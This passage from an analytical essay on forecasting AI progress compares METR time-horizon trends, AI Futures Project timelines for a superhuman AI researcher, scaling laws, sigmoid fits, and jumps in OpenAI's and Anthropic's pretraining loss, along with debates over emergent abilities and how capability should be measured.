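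This human-relative horizon becomes infinite under ordinary conditions. In METR's logistic formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (H/t)^k, where H is again the 50% horizon and k is the steepness. If people have an H of one hour and a k of 0.5, and a model has an H of two hours and a k of 1, their success curves cross at four hours, where both succeed a third of the time. If the model's k is 0.75, the curves cross at eight hours. At 0.6 they cross at 64 hours, and at 0.55 they cross at 2,048 hours. At 0.5 they never cross and the model is ahead at every length, even though its 50% horizon is still two hours.

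An infinite time horizon in this sense is physically possible, because it means only that the model does better than a particular group of people on tasks of any length, including those at which both nearly always fail. METR's curve for its human testers, extended far beyond the tasks they attempted, implies that they would succeed at about 3% of month-long tasks.

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months in the period the post covers, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. A statistical comparison in the post favoured a hyperbola for the human-relative horizon and narrowly favoured an exponential for the 50% horizon. The result depended heavily on which models were included, and the fit left out GPT-2 and GPT-3.

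The date at which models would overtake people on tasks of every length also depends on how well the people perform. METR considers its testers a weak standard because they had poor incentives to finish long tasks. They succeeded at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, and with that success rate the hyperbola gives a date of September 2026. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of such tasks, the date moves to December 2026, and at 80% it moves to April 2027. Extending only the trend in k, which is much noisier, gives about 2029.

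An addendum to the post reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the testers' k, at least by this weak standard. The human-relative measure can therefore approach infinity while a model's 50% horizon is only about five hours, so that measure is a poor guide to when AI could take over long projects.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its simulation with one that treats capability as a function of effective compute. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Two months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they raised to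 about 75% in July.

By August the group had also become wary of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" in forecasts that rely on them. The first is that it is unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would amount to full automation of coding. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, and the forecasts differ vastly depending on the answer. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, so an engineer who works 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5. Two doublings later that value is 2, and the engineer works three times as fast.

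### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November 2026, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with its most aggressive settings, which were Daniel Kokotajlo's.

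They now forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. They calculated the date in several ways.

| What they extrapolated | How | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, the skill of choosing promising ideas and experiments | Straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
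| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Trend continued | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Straight line in the rate at which that gain grows | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Feedback from AI to research | Some time in 2027 |
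| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Simulation with further automation | Median of February 2027 |

The linear extrapolation of research taste gives 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. The forecast therefore depends more on the estimate of the current pace than on the future shape of the curve, and METR's range for that pace is wide. The exponential extrapolation gives the latest date because it tracks a different quantity. Lifland and colleagues suspect that this quantity grows faster than exponentially, though they also think staff may overstate it.

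The simulation's early date deserves the least confidence. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the remaining runs came from the edge of what the team had thought plausible. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They looked for why the earlier version had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

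They judged overall that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though measured capabilities had been behind it in July.

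Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and noted that small changes in acceleration can move the date a long way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the second half of the forecast, arguing that evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that matches experts in every field, because that step may need data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

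## The case for slowing growth

Other forecasters doubt that even the current pace can last. Developers make progress by increasing computing power and data much faster than results improve, and they cannot keep multiplying their spending forever. The time-horizon series may also be the early part of a sigmoid, which looks exponential until growth slows.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size, its training text or its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the best-known ones at OpenAI. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text and measured the loss. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed

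L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. If only one input is scarce, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text or 9,000 times as many parameters.

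The formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from it at the top of their range, though they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. Developers could therefore use small training runs to plan large ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

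Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.4 times as large and used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each in this case. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute because it was trained on about four times as much text. Developers got a one-off gain from the correction, but returns to further compute still diminished.

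Hoffmann and colleagues' work also appears to give a much larger exponent, about 0.3 against Kaplan's 0.048, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports. Most of the difference probably comes from how researchers treat the part of the loss that no model can remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, writes the law with that floor included:

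L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, A is a constant, and the exponent α applies only to the loss above the floor. The survey of scaling laws finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they omit the floor.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, the current loss is 2.1 and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in compute then halves the distance to the floor, so the loss falls to 1.9, then 1.8, then 1.75. The gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 3% of the total loss, but each is half of the remaining distance to the floor. Whether the returns look constant or fading therefore depends on where the floor is, which nobody knows.

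The exponents also hold only over a limited range of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that different scaling laws have similar slopes for training runs of about 10^19 to 10^22 operations, but diverge strongly above that. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the calculation for a million-fold increase is only a rough guide for today's models.

### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, who proposed a half-life explanation for the straight line in METR's data, calls the same scaling laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling" in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). If accuracy means one divided by the loss, Kaplan's exponent implies that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but in practice that power rarely exceeds 3.

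Ord applies this to model generations. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. On Kaplan's law, each of those increases cuts the loss by about 19%. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms divide the compute needed by about three each year. But they do so by the same factor at every level of accuracy, so the compute needed still grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

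Later training also shows diminishing returns to compute. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart in which accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required several times as much compute as the one before.

Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times the compute. Halving it again would take another million-fold increase, he said, and after that "probably it's game over". At Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold growth in compute per year, each million-fold increase takes about ten years.

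These figures do not by themselves imply that progress slows over time. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms, then the loss falls at a constant rate of about 12% a year under Kaplan's law. Ord agrees that progress has been impressive over time, though not relative to the resources used. On his account, company leaders were enthusiastic about the scaling laws because AI started out so cheap that they could increase spending thousands of times over. The paradox implies a slowdown only if developers run out of money, chips, electricity or text.

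The main reply is that loss is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4 used about 5,000 times the compute of GPT-2. Under Kaplan's law, that increase cuts the loss by roughly a third, but the time horizon rose 120-fold, from two seconds to about four minutes.

Small improvements can have such large effects because errors compound over a long task. Halving a model's failure rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete, as in the step-by-step explanation of the time horizon. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% does this, and so does raising it from 99.5% to 99.75%, although the second gain is half the size. Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and showed that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

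Ord allows that real-world effects and revenue might grow much faster than the technical measures. If revenue grows faster than spending, it would be rational for a few companies to each invest as much as they can, which is roughly what has happened.

However, this reply holds only while the failure rate per step keeps falling by the same share. Pretraining loss has a floor, and the failure rate may have one too, for example if some steps need information that the training text doesn't contain. Researchers have not established how loss relates to failures on real tasks, so scaling laws can't show whether the horizon will keep growing.

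### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizons

The most direct challenge to the exponential uses METR's own data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that those data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They used the 15 models that set the frontier when they were released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

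Ge and colleagues first fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, fell on 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. Kwa and colleagues had dismissed a slowdown because they found an inflection point far in the future.

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection in early June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the time horizon at that date. According to METR figures collected by the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, the horizon was 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve must therefore have been at roughly 1 hour 45 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at about three and a half hours.

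Ge and colleagues then offered a reason for the shape. In their second model, the horizon is the product of a base ability, which comes from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning ability, which only reasoning models have:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. r is zero for models that do not reason. Base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Reasoning ability was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress came from increasing data and model size until that became too expensive, and then from reasoning. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would level off. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

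They also proved a general result for the case where ability is the product of several technologies, each following a sigmoid, with evenly spaced inflection points. With three technologies, the growth rate is about three units until the first matures, then declines through two and one, and is close to zero after the last matures. The early part of this curve, seen alone, looks exponential.

In this simplified form, the growth rate can only fall, but METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up only because its reasoning term switches on when the first reasoning model appears. A future breakthrough could also speed up growth, and the data don't show how often to expect one.

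### How well the curves fitted

Ge and colleagues fitted five curves to a set of models and compared the curves' mean squared error on those same models. The square root of that error shows how far a curve typically misses, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
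| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this same error, measured in minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a tenfold miss the same weight whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours. When error is measured in minutes, the fit depends almost entirely on the most recent models. A curve that put GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2 would be off by 18 seconds, while a curve that missed GPT-5 by 10% would be off by 14 minutes. The sigmoid therefore had the lower error mostly because it matched a handful of models from 2025, whose horizons rose by roughly similar numbers of minutes from one to the next.

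Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They warned that the comparison was unfair because the curves were fitted by minimising different quantities, that their curves had more parameters than METR's, and that they had too little data to test any curve on AI models left out of the fit. They described the assumption that base and reasoning abilities multiply as plausible but unproven, and said that two components were probably too few. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

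The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, has a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast but repeats that the inflection point has passed. Later models have provided a test of this empirical claim.

### The forecast against later models

There was already evidence against the single sigmoid when the preprint appeared. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of a little under five hours on the original tasks. That was above the curve's implied ceiling of three and a half hours, though METR's uncertainty interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, five hours, exceeded the ceiling. By November 2026 the best models had reached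 about a working week, more than ten times the ceiling.

METR measured the later horizons on its newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the older ones. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about five and a half hours, and the forecast still fails.

The model with separate base and reasoning abilities allowed more growth. Until mid-2026 it stayed close to METR's long-run trend, which would have put the horizon at roughly four to seven hours in June. By then each ability was at least halfway to its ceiling, so neither could more than double, and the horizon could at most quadruple, to just under 30 hours. The likely plateau was much lower. A 40-hour working week exceeds even the upper limit. The 40-hour figure is too imprecise to rule out the model on its own, but METR also reported no lengthening of the doubling time after July, when the model's curve should have begun to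 flatten.

These failed predictions refute the specific ceilings and the claim that growth had already passed its fastest point, but not the idea that progress comes in overlapping waves, each of which runs out. The speed-up since 2024 fits that idea well, and a further wave, or a longer reasoning wave than Ge and colleagues expected, would explain why their plateau did not arrive. But because any delay can be explained this way, the idea does not predict when growth will slow.

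### Why the ceiling is hard to see

A sigmoid grows at its initial rate multiplied by 1 − h/K, where h is the current level and K is the ceiling, so a distant ceiling barely affects the data. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and would double every 3.6 months if it were far from any ceiling.

| Ceiling | Doubling time now | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 3.60 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
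| 40,000 hours | 3.60 months | 400 hours | 3,700 hours |
| 4,000 hours | 3.64 months | 370 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 400 hours | 4.00 months | 210 hours | 370 hours |

Even a ceiling of 400 hours, only ten times the current level, lengthens today's doubling time by about 11%, which is well within the uncertainty of METR's January estimate. The data so far therefore give little reason to prefer one of the four rows over another, and a forecast that allows for all of them ranges from 370 to 4,100 hours in two years.

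This also explains why METR and Ge et al. fit the same kind of curve but placed its inflection point so differently. When the data barely constrain K, its value depends on other choices, such as which models to include and whether to measure errors in minutes or on a logarithmic scale.

An independent estimate of the ceiling would help predict when growth will slow. Astral Codex Ten's May 2026 reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, notes that epidemiologists can predict when an epidemic will slow because they know roughly how many people it can infect. Aviation engineers could likewise have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Ramjets were the last in a series of engine types that each raised the airspeed record for a while. The record is a fair example in support of a slowdown, since each engine type followed its own S-curve and eventually nobody paid for a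 new one. But forecasters have also often predicted a plateau too early. Official forecasts kept predicting that annual solar installations would level off, and the United Nations made much the same mistake with falling birth rates.

AI forecasters can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but they don't know how much ability the next method will add. Astral Codex Ten suggests that anyone who treats the trend as a complete mystery should use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted a years has an a/(a + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026, so its chance of lasting at least two more years was 7/9, or 78%.

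How long the trend is likely to last depends on the starting date. Astral Codex Ten counts from the last time the trend changed, and METR's doubling time changed around 2024. By that count, the current rate was about two years old, and the same rule gives it only an even chance of lasting another two.

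## The case for jumps between model generations

METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Forecasters who think progress comes in jumps believe the two are connected. In their view, ability rises sharply when a developer finishes an unusually good training run or finds a new method, and changes much less in between, so any smooth growth rate is an average of fast and slow periods.

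Suppose that five successive generations multiply some ability by 1.2, 8, 1.1, 1.3 and 6. The total gain is about 82-fold, the same as from a constant factor of 2.4 per generation. A forecaster who used 2.4 would predict the total correctly but miss the gain in every generation. Jumps are therefore compatible with a constant long-run rate if their size and frequency stay about the same, but they make the next model much harder to forecast.

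### OpenAI's loss series

The best evidence for jumps comes from the log-perplexity figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI in November 2026. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the third model.

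Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the series for METR with two straight lines joined at a break in February 2026. The loss fell about 0.022 per year before the break and about 0.156 per year after it, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months from February to November 2026 (about 0.12) than in the four years from 2022 through 2025 (about 0.09). According to a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

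Even the slow early slope is an average of one drop and a long, nearly flat period. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other, and this was most of the fall before 2026. The loss then hardly changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and partly to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

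LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more specific account in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while the largest training runs usually take three or four. That would have given OpenAI time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the delayed research and then use the extra computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim this is certainly what happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

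A rough calculation suggests that the delay could be long enough to explain the fall. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 30 times as much effective compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, two years of accumulated research provide a factor of nine. The remaining factor is a little over three and would come from more training compute, which developers have typically increased by more than that in a single year. The law comes from small models and web text, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

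Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Only its shape can be compared with that of OpenAI's curve. Techkoll reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

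This difference is evidence against AI-assisted research being the main cause of OpenAI's break. Both companies use AI heavily in their research, so that help should have bent both curves by similar amounts. A backlog at OpenAI would explain why its curve bent more, though the two companies could still share a smaller acceleration.

The next few models should help settle the matter. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. If the steep fall in 2026 came from clearing a backlog, OpenAI should return to roughly that pace and take about a year and a half to get from 0.76 to 0.70. At the pace since February, it would take less than five months.

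The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible because OpenAI's held-out sample is small. He also raises the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as a possible source of error. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens, a model might have an average loss of 0.90 per token. If another tokenizer cuts the same passage into 240 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average loss of 0.94. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected its figures for this. The change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and so exaggerated the later speed-up, but it could not have produced a break in 2026 itself.

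A change in the training text is harder to exclude. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the standard model designs and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. They found that better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over those years, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If OpenAI began training on more code resembling its own in 2026, its models' loss on OpenAI's code would have fallen faster than their general ability rose. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that general ability also rose a good deal.

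### Pretraining and reinforcement learning on separate schedules

Loss does not reflect later training, so Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's AECI. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

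GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that did not use long reasoning, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. Ranking models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, which is one of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a common limit on development.

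Pretraining and reinforcement learning advance on separate schedules. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's progress came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning, and in 2026 pretraining began to contribute again. Epoch AI likewise dates an acceleration in capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models. If each kind of training has its own jumps, a single growth rate per generation mixes two processes.

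Developers have a reason to alternate between pretraining and later training, because they put their computing power where it currently improves models most. According to *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, spending on later training was about 30 times as efficient at the margin as spending on pretraining, partly because very large models were too hard to serve to customers. The review predicted that the balance would soon shift back if reinforcement learning began to scale less well. Developers did return to pretraining in 2026, but the backlog at OpenAI may explain this just as well as any fall in the returns to reinforcement learning.

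Alternation could also explain why, in METR's data, OpenAI's loss has a sharp break in early 2026 but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has one at that time. In a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in long reasoning. Models that improve at this can score higher on benchmarks while their loss hardly changes. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens freely, so they reflect both this skill and the quality of the base model. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

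For example, suppose that pretraining adds 2 points a year to an index and reinforcement learning adds 13, and that after a break they add 11 and 4. The index rises by 15 points a year throughout, although both components changed pace abruptly. This fits the view that the index grows at a constant rate, but the rate held only because pretraining sped up by as much as reinforcement learning slowed down, and nothing guarantees that future changes will offset each other.

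### The Mythos jump

A second case is Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 as the first of a new family of Anthropic models larger than Opus. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later and scored only one point above the line, which is within the margin of error. This pattern fits a jump tied to a particular training run better than a general speed-up in Anthropic's research, which should have lifted Opus 4.7 too.

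*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the Mythos jump higher, at more than eight months of progress in two. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains the company could identify came from human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly, but it withheld the details as sensitive. The article adds that Anthropic probably also scaled up its training compute. Benjamin Todd was similarly cautious in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Mythos was a single data point and the jump might have come from an unusually large increase in compute, which would be hard to repeat.

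Later models have made a pure jump less likely. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos, with the same rate before and after, fits the public models alone. It no longer fits once METR adds the internal models that Anthropic had not released. Those models also raised the estimated speed-up on the AECI from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

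However, a jump and a faster rate can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a step at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this fit the data quite well. In this version, part of what METR measured as acceleration is a one-off gain. The redrawn trend leaves out the smaller Sonnet models, and a curve with both a step and a new slope can fit a short series more easily than a curve with only one of them, so the good fit is weak evidence for the exact split between the jump and the faster rate.

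### Abilities that nobody forecast

Developers can forecast loss quite well, and Kaplan says loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki claims that nobody could have known beforehand which particular abilities would come with which loss.

GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively in written steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Models below 0.8 gained what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and the important results began when it switched to the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more such abilities between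 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

If this is right, forecasters can extrapolate the loss without learning what a model at that loss will be able to do. Equal drops in loss may also bring unequal gains in ability. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible loss, whose value is unknown. If so, the loss curve could flatten while abilities kept growing quickly.

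The list of thresholds has two weaknesses. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, with only one model at each level. Each new base model also came with better post-training, more computing power per answer, or both, so the lower loss may not have produced the new ability. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for instance, used about 10,000 agents.

### Jumps in ability and jumps in scores

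Researchers have argued about sudden abilities since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was arithmetic on numbers of up to three digits. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

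Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and the marker accepts it only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its score is

p^10

If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, raising its per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% raises its score from 0.1% to 3%, which looks like no ability. An equal increase in per-token accuracy, from 70% to 90%, raises the score from 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more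 than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing.

An ability has jumped if a measure that gives partial credit jumps too. If that measure rises smoothly while the pass rate jumps, the jump is only in the score. The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss cannot come from a pass mark, because loss gives credit for every small improvement in prediction. The measurement could still be flawed in the ways already described, through the tokenizer or the test data.

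The mathematical results are harder to judge. A proof is either right or wrong, so a nearly correct one doesn't count as a solution. If a proof needs 100 steps and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A gradual improvement could therefore have taken OpenAI's models from almost no results to many. The spacing of the models would have added to the effect. When one base model has a much lower loss than the last, an ability that develops gradually between those two levels seems to appear all at once because there is no model in between.

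Yet a jump in an all-or-nothing score can matter as much as a jump in ability. Nobody can use a proof that is 95% right, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step does little harm. Schaeffer and colleagues' result mainly gives hope for forecasting, since a smooth measure can in principle give warning before the pass rate moves. But forecasters have to choose the right measure in advance and know roughly how many steps must succeed together. They have no such measure for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

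A smooth average can also hide real jumps. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen followed five training runs of English language models and recorded the loss on each of a million unseen tokens. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were surprisingly similar across runs. The average can still decline steadily because the sudden changes happen at different times. Similarly, a capability index built from many benchmarks may rise at a constant rate while the individual skills it measures appear abruptly.

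## The view that the shape depends on the scale

The arguments for constant, accelerating, slowing and uneven growth all rest on the shape of a curve. Some writers think the shape means little, because it depends on the units of the vertical axis and there are no agreed units for capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, that no existing measure gives AI capability a good vertical axis.

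Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some test. The table gives those scores and two transformations of them.

| Year | Score s | 2^s | √s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |

Progress is steady in the score column, exponential in the next and slowing in the last. All three columns rank the models in the same order, so if the scores show only which model is better, the data give no reason to prefer one column over the others. Any rising curve can be rescaled in the same way to look steady, exponential or slowing.

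### The ECI and the time horizon

The two best-known charts of AI progress differ in roughly this way. The best ECI scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the charts show essentially the same trend, with one axis transformed.

| Model | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
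|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 | 4 minutes | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 293 minutes | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 719 minutes | 7.5 |

Each doubling of the time horizon came with a gain of 3.8 ECI points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and 3.9 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 3.3 months, close to the 3.5 months that *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives for recent models.

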